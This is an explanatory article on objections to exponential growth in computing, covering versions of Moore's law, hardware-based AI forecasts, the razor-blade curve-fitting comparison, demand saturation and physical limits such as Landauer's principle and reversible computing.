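# Objections to exponential growth in computing: physical limits, economic limits and the razor-blade comparison

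## What is said to grow, and what the objection claims

Objections to exponential growth in computing are arguments that computer hardware cannot keep improving by a steady percentage every year, as it has since the mid-twentieth century. They matter mainly as replies to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because many of these forecasts extrapolate from past growth in computing power.

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small voltage at one terminal turns a current on or off. Computers do arithmetic by combining many of these switches. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Manufacturers print this pattern onto the silicon with light, so a chip with twice as many transistors need not cost twice as much to make.

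### Moore's law and its versions

The best-known statement of the trend is *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which Gordon Moore published while he was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and package. Past some point, though, defects spoil so many of the more complicated chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components in 1965. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components in 1975. (Sixteen doublings from the single transistor of 1959 make 65,536.) His evidence was thin, since he drew his line through just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum.

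Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined what had caused the growth. He estimated that the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959 and that finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, which together give a factor of 640. Yearly doubling required about 65,000, and Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but little wasted space was left, and he thought better designs could add at most another factor of four. He therefore lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this lowered forecast Moore's law.

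Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how the statement changed afterwards. In 1975 Moore himself switched from the chip with the cheapest components to the most complex chip on the market. During the 1980s people began to quote a doubling time of 18 months. Moore denied ever having given that figure, and a colleague at Intel had apparently reached it by combining the two-year rule with rising clock frequencies. In the 1990s writers applied the 18 months to the processing power of a chip, to computing power in general and to its price. The choice of doubling time matters because a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

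Tuomi concluded that none of these versions had ever fitted the data properly. As a long-run average, though, the two-year version fits better than that. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) shows transistor counts doubling about every two years for more than half a century.

### Five quantities

"Computing power" can mean several things besides transistors per chip. Clock speed, the number of ticks per second at which a chip's circuits step forward, is a poor guide to how much work the chip does. The Intel 8088 of the early personal computers needed about twelve ticks for one instruction, by Tuomi's account, while chips of around 2002 could finish three or more instructions in one tick. Operations per joule measures how much arithmetic a chip does for a given amount of energy, and so how much heat its owner must remove. Operations per dollar, or price-performance, measures how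 much computing a buyer gets for the money. The world's total computing power depends on all of these and on how many chips people buy.

People conflate these quantities because they rose together for decades. Moore had noticed in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit of area, so shrinking the parts improved several measures at once. But these measures don't have to rise together. Processor clock speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, while transistor counts kept doubling.

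Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on the AI industry, finds different growth rates for different quantities. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold a year, and the computing used to train a leading language model grows fivefold. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading hardware doubles about every two years.

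The gap was widest just after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, because most buyers were still paying for the same generation of chips. Yet by Epoch AI's figures, quarterly additions of computing capacity were growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023. The performance-per-dollar figure is an average over what customers bought, so it reflects their choices and the profit margins of Nvidia, the largest seller, as well as the engineering.

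### Four growth curves

The word "exponential" has a narrower meaning than "fast". A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the starting value and T is the constant doubling time. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Hardware charts nearly always use a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, because it turns the curve into a straight line.

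Three other curves come up in arguments about computing:

- Power-law growth follows x = a·tᵏ with a fixed exponent k. Its doubling times lengthen, so any exponential curve eventually overtakes it.
- Hyperbolic growth follows x = C/(t* − t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at the finite date t*.
- Logistic growth follows x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))). It looks exponential at first, passes half its ceiling K at time m, and then levels off.

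The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach a given multiple of its starting value if the first doubling takes two years. The power law is a square law, and the logistic curve levels off at 100 times its starting value.

| Multiple of start | Exponential | Power law | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
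| 64 | 12.0 | 33.8 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| 1,024 | 20.0 | 149.7 | just under 4 | never |

The curves in the exponential and logistic columns reach four times the starting value about eleven days apart, and no record of computer hardware is precise enough to show that difference. Even at 32 times the starting value, a third of the way to the ceiling, the logistic curve is less than a year behind the exponential one. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. Estimating where the ceiling is requires some knowledge of what causes it.

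### Why AI forecasters extended the curve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. On that view, the date of human-level AI depends largely on hardware, and Moravec (1998) tried to estimate it in two steps in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

Moravec first estimated how much computing power would match a brain. The retina detects edges and motion about ten million times per second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would match the retina at a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec then plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, using 150 machines that included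 mechanical calculators and computers built from relays and vacuum tubes. That power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He extended the curve and projected that cheap machines with the power of a brain would arrive in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) did the same on a larger scale in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted 49 machines and found that the doubling time was three years before 1950 and had shrunk to one year by the time he wrote. He called the pattern double exponential because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve is steeper than an exponential one but, unlike a hyperbolic one, stays finite at every date.

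In Kurzweil's model behind the curve, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the amount of computing done. If spending is constant, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too. These results depend heavily on the assumption that each unit of computing yields as much new knowledge as the last, which would fail if improvements became harder to find.

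Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He saw Moore's law as only the fifth in a series of computing technologies. He expected it to end by 2019 and another technology to take over, and he gave the same answer to critics of extrapolation. He granted that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that the software would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from brain scans. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also used hardware estimates in a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

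These forecasts are far more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the forecast by ten doublings, or ten years if computers double yearly. Personal computers of 1997 managed a little over 100 MIPS (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*), so a machine with 100 million MIPS was about twenty doublings away. It would arrive around 2017 if each doubling took one year, around 2037 if each took two, and around 2057 if each took three. A critic who shows that doubling times are lengthening can therefore move the forecast by decades without making any argument about brains or software.

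### The objection as people put it

Critics had made this point in futurist circles by the early 2000s. In *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, Finney (2002) shared with a mailing list a trade-press report that chip technology would hit a wall in about a decade. Finney's message also allowed for different "flavors" of the law with different doubling times.

On 29 January 2008, Thomas McCabe posted *Singularity Objections*, a list of objections and replies, to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. The singularity is a supposed future period in which machines smarter than people bring about extremely rapid change. One objection on the list is "Moore's Law is slowing down" (McCabe 2008). McCabe replies that the original law, which concerns transistors on a chip, had continued into 2007 and 2008, and that engineers expected it to continue for at least another decade.

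The reply was sound about transistor counts, but it did not answer a critic who had clock speed or price in mind. McCabe also listed the complaint that extrapolating graphs proves nothing, and he conceded that there was no certain evidence of AI in the near future. He based his case on growing processing power and better brain scanning, so he was still relying on one of the extrapolated trends.

The objection that "Moore's law is slowing down" can mean that growth must end some day, that it is ending now, or that its end would stop AI progress.

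Hardly anyone disputes that growth must end some day. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore himself said in 2003 that "No exponential change continues forever", and Kurzweil accepted that matter and energy set a limit, though he thought it was more than a century away. The claim matters because exponential growth approaches a limit quickly. Even a limit a thousand times higher than expected allows only ten more doublings, which would take twenty years at Moore's pace. But without an estimate of the limit, we can't work out when growth will end, so a forecast of growth over the next twenty years could still be right.

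Whether growth is ending depends on which quantity the speaker means. The chip-industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson championed Moore's law for more than forty years before giving it up. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) wrote that he did so because the cost of a given area of finished silicon was rising faster than the number of transistors manufacturers could fit into it. If so, shrinking transistors is no longer enough to lower the cost of each one, and that fall in cost was central to Moore's argument in 1965. The number of transistors per chip could still grow. AI performance per dollar could also rise, as Epoch AI found it did over the same years, because designers can get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

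The argument that a hardware slowdown would halt AI assumes that AI depends on the particular quantity that has stopped growing. History gives reason to doubt that the link is tight. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because research groups went from ten-million-dollar machines to ten-thousand-dollar workstations, as Moravec recounts. In 2023, AI got far more computing although computing had barely become cheaper, because spending rose. Budgets are limited, though, and if price-performance stood still, every further doubling of an AI system's computing would double its cost, unless better software reduced the need.

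Two comparisons with razors also appear in this debate. The blade-count comparison is about what a past curve can prove, and likens extending a hardware trend to extending the curve of blades per razor that *The Economist* drew in March 2006. The pricing comparison is about who pays for the next generation of chips. It concerns whether progress in computing depends on repeated sales, as razor-and-blades pricing does when a firm sells the handle cheaply and earns its profit on the blades.

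## The razor comparison: counting blades and extending the curve

On 16 March 2006 *The Economist* asked in a short article whether razor blades had a Moore's law of their own. Gillette had just put five blades on its newest razor, the Fusion, and the magazine plotted the number of blades per razor against the year each number first went on sale. The article was about shaving and Moore's law and did not discuss AI.

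*Infinitesimal razor blades* (Improbable Research, 2006) reprinted the forecast but noted that with only five data points, it was hard to be sure which curve the blade counts were following. On a power law, the 14-blade razor would arrive in 2100. But manufacturers had recently been adding blades so quickly that the curve might be a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. *Gillette Razor Blade Hyperdrive* (Consumerist, 2006) described this as "razor blade hyperdrive in the next few years".

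### Fitting curves to five launches

Gillette's first razor with a disposable blade went on sale in 1903. Its two-blade Trac II followed in 1971 and its three-blade Mach3 in 1998. Schick, a rival, released the four-blade Quattro in 2003, and Gillette released the five-blade Fusion in 2006. The gaps between launches were 68, 27, 5 and 3 years, which is why the end of the chart looks steep.

A hyperbola has two adjustable numbers: the date at which it reaches infinity and a constant that sets its height. One choice of the two gives

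blades = 60 / (2018 − year)

This curve passes exactly through the last three points, with three blades in 1998, four in 2003 and five in 2006. Two points are enough to determine the curve's two parameters, so the third tests the fit. The curve predicts six blades in 2008, seven in 2009, ten in 2012, sixty in 2017 and infinitely many in 2018.

That curve fits the early razors much worse. It puts the first blade in 1958, 55 years late, and the second in 1988, 17 years late. Fitting the first two points instead gives 136 / (2039 − year) and moves the date of infinite blades to 2039. This second curve misses each of the other three launches by less than six years, so it arguably describes the whole century better, though it fits the recent launches less closely.

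Small errors in the dates matter too. Some chronologies put the Quattro's launch in 2004 rather than 2003. A hyperbola through four blades in 2004 and five in 2006 reaches infinity in 2014, four years earlier than it would with the 2003 date.

An exponential curve through the first and last points doubles every 44 years and gives about seven blades in 2026. It fits the launches in between poorly, putting the second blade in 1947, the third in 1973 and the fourth around 1992. A power law needs a starting date. If the blades beyond the first grow as a power of the time since 1903, a curve through the 1971 and 2006 launches has an exponent of about 3.3 and reaches 36 blades in 2100, well above the 14 in *The Economist*.

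| Curve | Launches it passes through | Second blade (actually 1971) | Blades in 2026 | Blades in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, 60 / (2018 − year) | 1998, 2003, 2006 | 1988 | infinite since 2018 | no value |
| Hyperbola, 136 / (2039 − year) | 1903, 1971 | 1971 | 10.5 | infinite since 2039 |
| Exponential | 1903, 2006 | 1947 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| Power law | 1903, 1971, 2006 | 1971 | 8.2 | 35.9 |

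Many different curves fit the five launches because the number of blades had grown only fivefold, little more than two doublings. Most growth curves look alike over so short a range, and whole-number blade counts hide any finer differences.

The timing of the chart also affected its shape. The highest blade count among razors on sale changes only when a company launches a new razor, and launches prompt people to draw the chart. Few people would have drawn one in 1997, when the newest point was 26 years old. A chart drawn just after a launch ends on a rise and leaves out any wait that follows.

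### How the joke reached the singularity

People had been making fun of blade counts for decades. *Saturday Night Live* ran a spoof advertisement for a three-blade razor in 1975, and a 2004 joke in *The Onion* anticipated the five-blade razor. Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades* repeated the forecast of 14 blades and added that nanobots would surely be removing hair in the shower by 2100.

Readers of the academic blog Crooked Timber (2006) took the hyperbola more literally. One predicted that shaving as we know it would not exist in 2015, presumably because a virus would have altered our skin cells so that beards no longer grew. Serious forecasters similarly conclude that something new must take over at the date when their curve goes to infinity. The same reader also gave the standard reply, "If something cannot go on forever it won't." Another noted that the number of decorative portholes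 on Buick cars had never gone above four, and concluded that there are limits to what people can be sold.

The novelist Mark Rayner made the link to AI explicit in *Waiting for the razor-blade singularity* (2011). He proposed consulting Ray Kurzweil, reasoning that each extra blade needs new technology, just as each doubling of chip power does. If the growth in blades was hyperbolic, he wrote, the singularity would arrive by 2015. He also noted that razors had been stuck at five blades for nearly five years.

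The joke works against a forecast of infinite growth at a finite date, which Kurzweil did not make. Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* explains that a function such as 1/(t − t₀) has a true singularity at t₀, where it is undefined, while the exponential growth central to Kurzweil's thinking stays finite at every date. Kurzweil had answered the same point within weeks of the razor article, in reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had described the growth of machine intelligence in The Technium as a curve that seems to approach infinity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) said that the singularity metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, rather than to a point of infinity.

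People often confused the curves. *Where is the Power?*, a 2006 economics blog post, called the blade chart hyperbolic and then described it as a steeper version of the "Power Curve" that people apply to microchips. Moore's law describes exponential growth, which is neither hyperbolic nor a power law.

### What happened to razors

The blade count rose again, but more slowly than the steep hyperbola. In February 2012 the distributor Pace Shave began selling razors by the Korean manufacturer Dorco directly to American customers, including what it called the world's first six-blade system (Pace Shave, 2012). A seven-blade model followed in October 2015, according to Dorco USA's *Dorco® USA Releases Pace 7 for Men* (2015). Dorco's advertised list of world firsts ends with the seven-blade razor, and the record appears to have stayed at seven, with no jump in 2018.

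The larger brands stopped earlier. The gadget magazine T3 described the mainstream makers as having edged their way to five blades when Dorco went to seven. How well a forecast did therefore depends on whose razors we count. Across all makers the highest count is seven, and the exponential curve's 6.8 looks excellent. For Gillette alone it is five, as it was in 2006, and the same curve is more than a third too high. (Even that five depends on a convention, since the Fusion has a sixth blade on the back for trimming.)

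The exponential curve's success with the all-maker count is also partly luck. The curve put the sixth blade in late 2017 and the seventh in 2027. Dorco reached those counts about five and twelve years early and then apparently stopped adding blades, so the rising curve happens to meet the flat count at about the present date. The curve reaches eight blades by 2036.

Electric shavers cut differently and don't belong on the same chart, but their recent history is similar. iF Design's *Arch 6blades Men's Shaver ES-LSseries* (2022) dates the launch of Panasonic's first six-blade model to 2021. Panasonic was still launching six-blade models in November 2026, when it introduced its most advanced one (Panasonic, 2026).

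Adding a blade is harder than the jokes suggest. Hammack (2005), in *The High-Tech Razor*, a radio commentary on engineering, described how Gillette went from two blades to three. A blade pulls a hair up as it cuts, and the next blade cuts the hair again before it can slip back. Gillette's engineers measured this with a microscope and a laser, then built a computer model of shaving. They used it to find that a third blade would cut about 40% more hair but would also tear the skin slightly. Tilting the third blade solved that problem but left too little room in the cartridge. Thinner blades would have fitted, but a hair could break or blunt their edges, so the engineers gave them a diamond coating. Hammack put the total cost at about $750 million.

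The slowdown has two plausible causes. Hair and skin stay the same size however much manufacturing improves, so blades can't keep shrinking to make room for more. Each extra blade also improves the shave less, because a shave can't get closer than smooth skin. Pace Shave said that tests proved higher blade counts gave a closer shave, but it was selling the razors and gave no figures. Dorco USA made its three-, four-, six- and seven-blade cartridges fit the same handle, and priced its seven-blade razor at least 25% below most competitors' best models. That discount suggests that shoppers didn't value razors for the number of blades.

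### When buyers have enough

A trend can also stop because nobody needs more, even when engineers could continue it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave an example in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). When he directed the laboratory, he had to persuade sponsors that technology was changing fast, and he used the storage on Apple's iPod music player as evidence. The storage a buyer could get for at most $400 rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 by 2003, 40 by 2004, 80 by 2006 and 160 in 2007.

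Brooks wrote that this trend should have produced a $400 iPod with 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone of that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400. His extrapolation is a little generous because it assumes that storage doubled every year, when it actually doubled four times in five years. At that slower pace, the forecast would be about 41,000 gigabytes, which is still 160 times the iPhone's capacity.

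Brooks's explanation was that the iPod had become big enough for any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos. Arithmetic supports this. At 128 kilobits per second, a common setting for music files at the time, 160 gigabytes hold nearly four months of continuous music. The forecast 160,000 gigabytes would hold more than 300 years.

The example is imperfect because part of the gap comes from a change of technology. The 160-gigabyte iPod stored music on a small hard disk, while the iPhone uses flash memory chips, which cost more per gigabyte. But demand could have kept the hard-disk player on the market, and too few customers wanted to carry that much music in a pocket.

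The iPod figures looked like a better trend than the razor-blade counts. They covered four doublings and measured something buyers cared about, and nothing in them before 2007 suggested that the trend was about to end. It ended because one person can listen to only so much music, a limit the figures didn't show.

### Testing the comparison against chips

Blade counts have doubled fewer than three times in more than a century, while transistor counts have doubled at least 25 times in about half that time, growing by a factor of more than 30 million. Over that much growth, a power law or a hyperbola would have bent visibly away from an exponential's straight line on a logarithmic chart. Only a logistic curve with a distant ceiling could still have looked exponential.

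The length of the record can't fully explain why Moore's forecast did so much better than the razor forecast. Moore had five data points in 1965, as many as *The Economist* had for razors, and the forecast held for ten years. But Moore also had a reason to expect the count to rise, which was the falling cost of each component. In 1975 Moore used the same kind of reasoning to lower the forecast before the data required it, because little wasted space was left on the chip. Nobody could have revised the razor forecast this way, because the curve came with no explanation of why more blades would be added. These two cases can't show how well such extrapolations do on average, which is a question for statistical tests.

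The quantities also differ in their value to users. Doubling the operations per second lets a computer do the same job in half the time, or a job twice as large in the same time, provided the program can use them, whereas doubling the number of blades doesn't halve the time it takes to shave. This defence fits computing speed and price-performance better than it fits transistor counts. A transistor is a part, like a blade, and the number of parts is a poor measure of a product unless designers find good uses for them.

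Demand is another difference, at least for now. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing much faster than performance per dollar. Buyers are therefore spending more in total, which people don't usually do when they have enough of something. Demand for computing is also harder to saturate than demand for music storage, because a customer with enough computing for one job can start another. Still, strong demand now is weak evidence about demand ten years from now, as it was for the iPod in 2006.

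The comparison is most useful as a demand for a mechanism. Suppose someone took the steep blade curve seriously. Its rate of growth is

d(blades)/dt = blades² / 60

so a razor with twice as many blades would have to gain new ones four times as fast. That would require each blade to make the next ones much easier to add, and Hammack's story of the third blade suggests the opposite. Models of AI progress often start from an equation of this kind and derive the curve from it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* begins with the simplest case, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its own size and the result is an exponential. Kurzweil's model of computing, in which computers help people to design better computers, also works through feedback. Such models may be wrong, but a critic can say which assumption is wrong and look for evidence about it. Pointing out that razors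 don't have infinitely many blades leaves those assumptions untouched.

Brooks suggested a mechanism for Moore's law that razors lack. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a charge or voltage is present, and that difference stays just as clear as the components get smaller, whereas a blade has to stand up to a hair, which never shrinks. The shrinking must stop once a component holds so few electrons that quantum effects dominate, because the circuit can then no longer detect the difference reliably. Brooks thought that silicon chips had already reached that point in 2017.

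## Theory: what physics forbids

Brooks's limit applies to circuits that store each bit as a small electric charge. Other limits follow from quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, so they apply to every computer, whatever it is made of. They show that growth must stop somewhere, but the most general ones are so far beyond present machines that they can't affect a forecast for this century. The limits close to present chips all depend on assumptions about how engineers will build the next chips.

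### The one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum possible speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A computer has to change bits, which means moving a physical system into a state that can be distinguished from the old one by measurement. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change.

The simplest quantum bit is an equal mixture of two energy levels. If one level has no energy and the other has energy 2E, the average is E. The two parts of the mixture behave like clock hands that drift apart at a rate of 2E/ħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The bit has flipped once the hands are half a turn apart, an angle of π, which takes a time

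t = πħ / 2E

A logic gate with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate slows down in proportion. A kilogram of matter can supply at most 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the energy equivalent of its whole mass (E = mc²), so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

MIT Technology Review surveyed the limits of computing in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the survey, current technology is roughly 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the limit on speed. That gap is 116 doublings, which would take about 230 years at Moore's pace. The exact starting point hardly matters, because although a multiplication on a chip takes thousands of Lloyd's single-bit steps, counting each one as 4,000 steps would shorten that time by only 24 years.

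Nobody knows how to build such a machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even with one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would release 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each one stored a bit that flipped 10¹⁵ times per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Reaching that from a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 83 doublings, or 166 years at one doubling every two years.

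Storage has a limit too. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

bits = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. Bekenstein's argument uses entropy, which measures how many different states a system could be in, and so how much information it could hold. A black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area. If some object held more information than the bound allows, dropping it into a black hole would lower the total entropy of the universe, and the second law of thermodynamics rules that out.

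The bound on memory for a kilogram within a radius of five centimetres is about 10⁴² bits, while a one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹². Lloyd thought that engineers might get closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed, because storing one bit per atom requires no exotic state of matter. One bit per atom would give 10²⁵ bits per kilogram, about forty doublings above the drive's capacity.

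MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) introduced the survey with the optimistic conclusion that although the easy shrinking of transistors has stalled, physics leaves plenty of room for improvement. The survey compared four limits, including Alexander Holevo's 1973 limit on how much information a stream of quantum particles can carry. The gap in speed looked hardest to close. Chips were closest to the limit on energy, using less than a million times the theoretical minimum.

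### Heat from erasing a bit

That floor is the Landauer limit. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. The bit may be 0 or 1 before erasure, but it is always 0 afterwards. The laws of physics never take two different starting states to the same final state, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 is preserved in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which now have twice as many possible states as before.

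Entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the number of possible states, so doubling W adds k ln 2. Multiplying by the temperature T turns this entropy into heat:

heat = kT ln 2

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Igor Markov reports in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014) that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

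*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. One operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times the Landauer limit. But the limit is for erasing a single bit, and one multiplication has to erase many. Two 16-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so at least 16 bits are erased, and efficiency can improve at most 15-million-fold. Conventional circuits also erase intermediate results, which lowers that maximum further.

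Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, made the same correction for 8-bit numbers. They counted eight lost bits per operation and rounded up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That puts the ceiling at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above their estimate of 10¹³ for typical chips in early 2025.

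The gap is smaller for single transistors. Physics World puts the energy of one switching event in a modern chip in the range of femtojoules, and one femtojoule is 350,000 times the Landauer limit. The survey's "less than six orders" is probably based on this comparison. A critic who uses the single-transistor figure gets a gap about 700 times smaller than an optimist who uses the uncorrected figure for a whole multiplication. At one doubling every two years, the critic's estimate puts the end of progress 19 years earlier.

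### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output also knows the input. AND loses information because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do without operations like AND.

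One replacement is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if both of them are 1. If the third input starts at 0, the third output is the AND of the other two, and the circuit loses no information because it still has the original inputs.

These leftover bits pile up, and erasing them would release the heat that the design is meant to avoid. Bennett's solution is to copy the finished answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the leftover bits to their starting values. The computer does roughly twice the work and needs extra memory in the meantime, but in principle it need not release any heat. Lloyd's speed bound still holds, since a gate needs energy to switch quickly, but a reversible machine can recover that energy.

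Recovering the energy takes time. An ordinary chip empties a charged transistor abruptly, and nearly all the stored energy becomes heat. A reversible chip has to move the charge gradually, and the heat per operation falls roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Cutting the heat tenfold this way makes each circuit about ten times slower, so doing the same work in the same time takes about ten times as many circuits. Errors also put a lower limit on the heat, because correcting an accidentally flipped bit means erasing unwanted information, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per error.

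Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in practice. Conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them, and changing the logic doesn't remove those losses. Researchers had built reversible superconducting circuits that ran below the Landauer limit at about 4 kelvin, but to Markov the designs didn't seem to scale. These are engineering objections, which a better circuit design could overcome.

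### A superconducting bit near the limit

In October 2026 a memory element came close to the Landauer limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, cooled a strip of niobium to 4.2 kelvin, about −269 °C, where it conducts electricity without resistance. They trapped a vortex in it, a tiny whirlpool of current, that could rest in either of two spots a few nanometres apart, which can stand for 0 and 1. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor tracked its position to within a fraction of a nanometre. The team calculated the work done in each cycle from how far the vortex's motion lagged behind the push.

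In one pair of spots, a full cycle took as little as four times the Landauer limit. At low frequencies the work fell below the limit, because the vortex had time to hop across by itself. This doesn't violate Landauer's principle, because a vortex that hops by itself can't store a bit for that long.

The steady pushing was not an erasure, because each cycle moved the vortex twice, always from a known position, and an erasure starts from an unknown one. So the team simulated an erasure and found that it used about five times as much energy as the limit at 150,000 cycles per second, the fastest rate they could test. They expect it to use about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles per second, their estimate of the bit's top speed.

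Adrien (2026) points out in *Cette mémoire approche la dépense énergétique fondamentale de la physique* that the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature and is only about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules at 4.2 kelvin. An operation that dissipates five times that amount uses one-fourteenth of the limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator must remove that heat, and even a perfect one needs about 70 joules of work for every joule it removes at 4.2 kelvin. With that work included, the total is exactly five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling saves no energy even in the ideal case.

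Real refrigerators do much worse. *Superconducting qubits in the millions* (2024), a study of large quantum computers, assumes 500 kilowatts of electricity for 500 watts of cooling at 4 kelvin.

*Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025), a review of the same field, describes smaller, even less efficient coolers that draw about 1,500 watts from the wall for each watt of cooling. At those rates, an erasure takes between 70 and 105 times the energy of the room-temperature limit.

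Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A thousandfold overhead would leave an advantage of about a thousand. Even that figure covers only a single memory bit and excludes the wires and circuits needed to read it. According to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), cooling and support electronics in larger superconducting systems draw tens of watts to kilowatts, far more than the circuits themselves use.

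Estimates for a whole chip show how much its efficiency depends on cooling. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) compares SPINIC, a superconducting chip for brain-like networks, with conventional chips. Before cooling is counted, SPINIC performs about 93,000 billion operations per second per watt, against 474 billion for Tianjic, a conventional chip of 2020. With a 300-fold allowance for cooling, SPINIC falls to 311 billion, below Tianjic. A version with more efficient superconducting circuits would still be ahead, at almost 9,000 billion. The paper calls the 300-fold allowance deliberately exaggerated, but it is smaller than the thousandfold figure for large cooling plants.

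### What limits present silicon

Leakage is one of the problems silicon chips face long before they reach the Landauer limit. A transistor's gate, the terminal that controls it, sits on an insulating layer that was only a few atoms thick by 2014, according to Markov. Electrons can cross a layer this thin by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets a particle pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over. The chance of this is roughly e^(−2κd), where d is the thickness of the layer and κ depends on the height of the barrier. Halving the thickness therefore raises the chance to its square root, so one in a million becomes one in a thousand.

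Leakage once looked likely to stop progress. In the early 2000s an industry roadmap projected that it would dominate power use by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older, flat kind would leak about 520 watts. The H100, which has that many transistors, uses 700 watts in total. Manufacturers avoided this problem by changing the transistor's shape. In a FinFET the gate wraps around a thin upright fin of silicon, which gives it better control of the current and leaves room for a thicker insulating layer. By the same calculation, 80 billion FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

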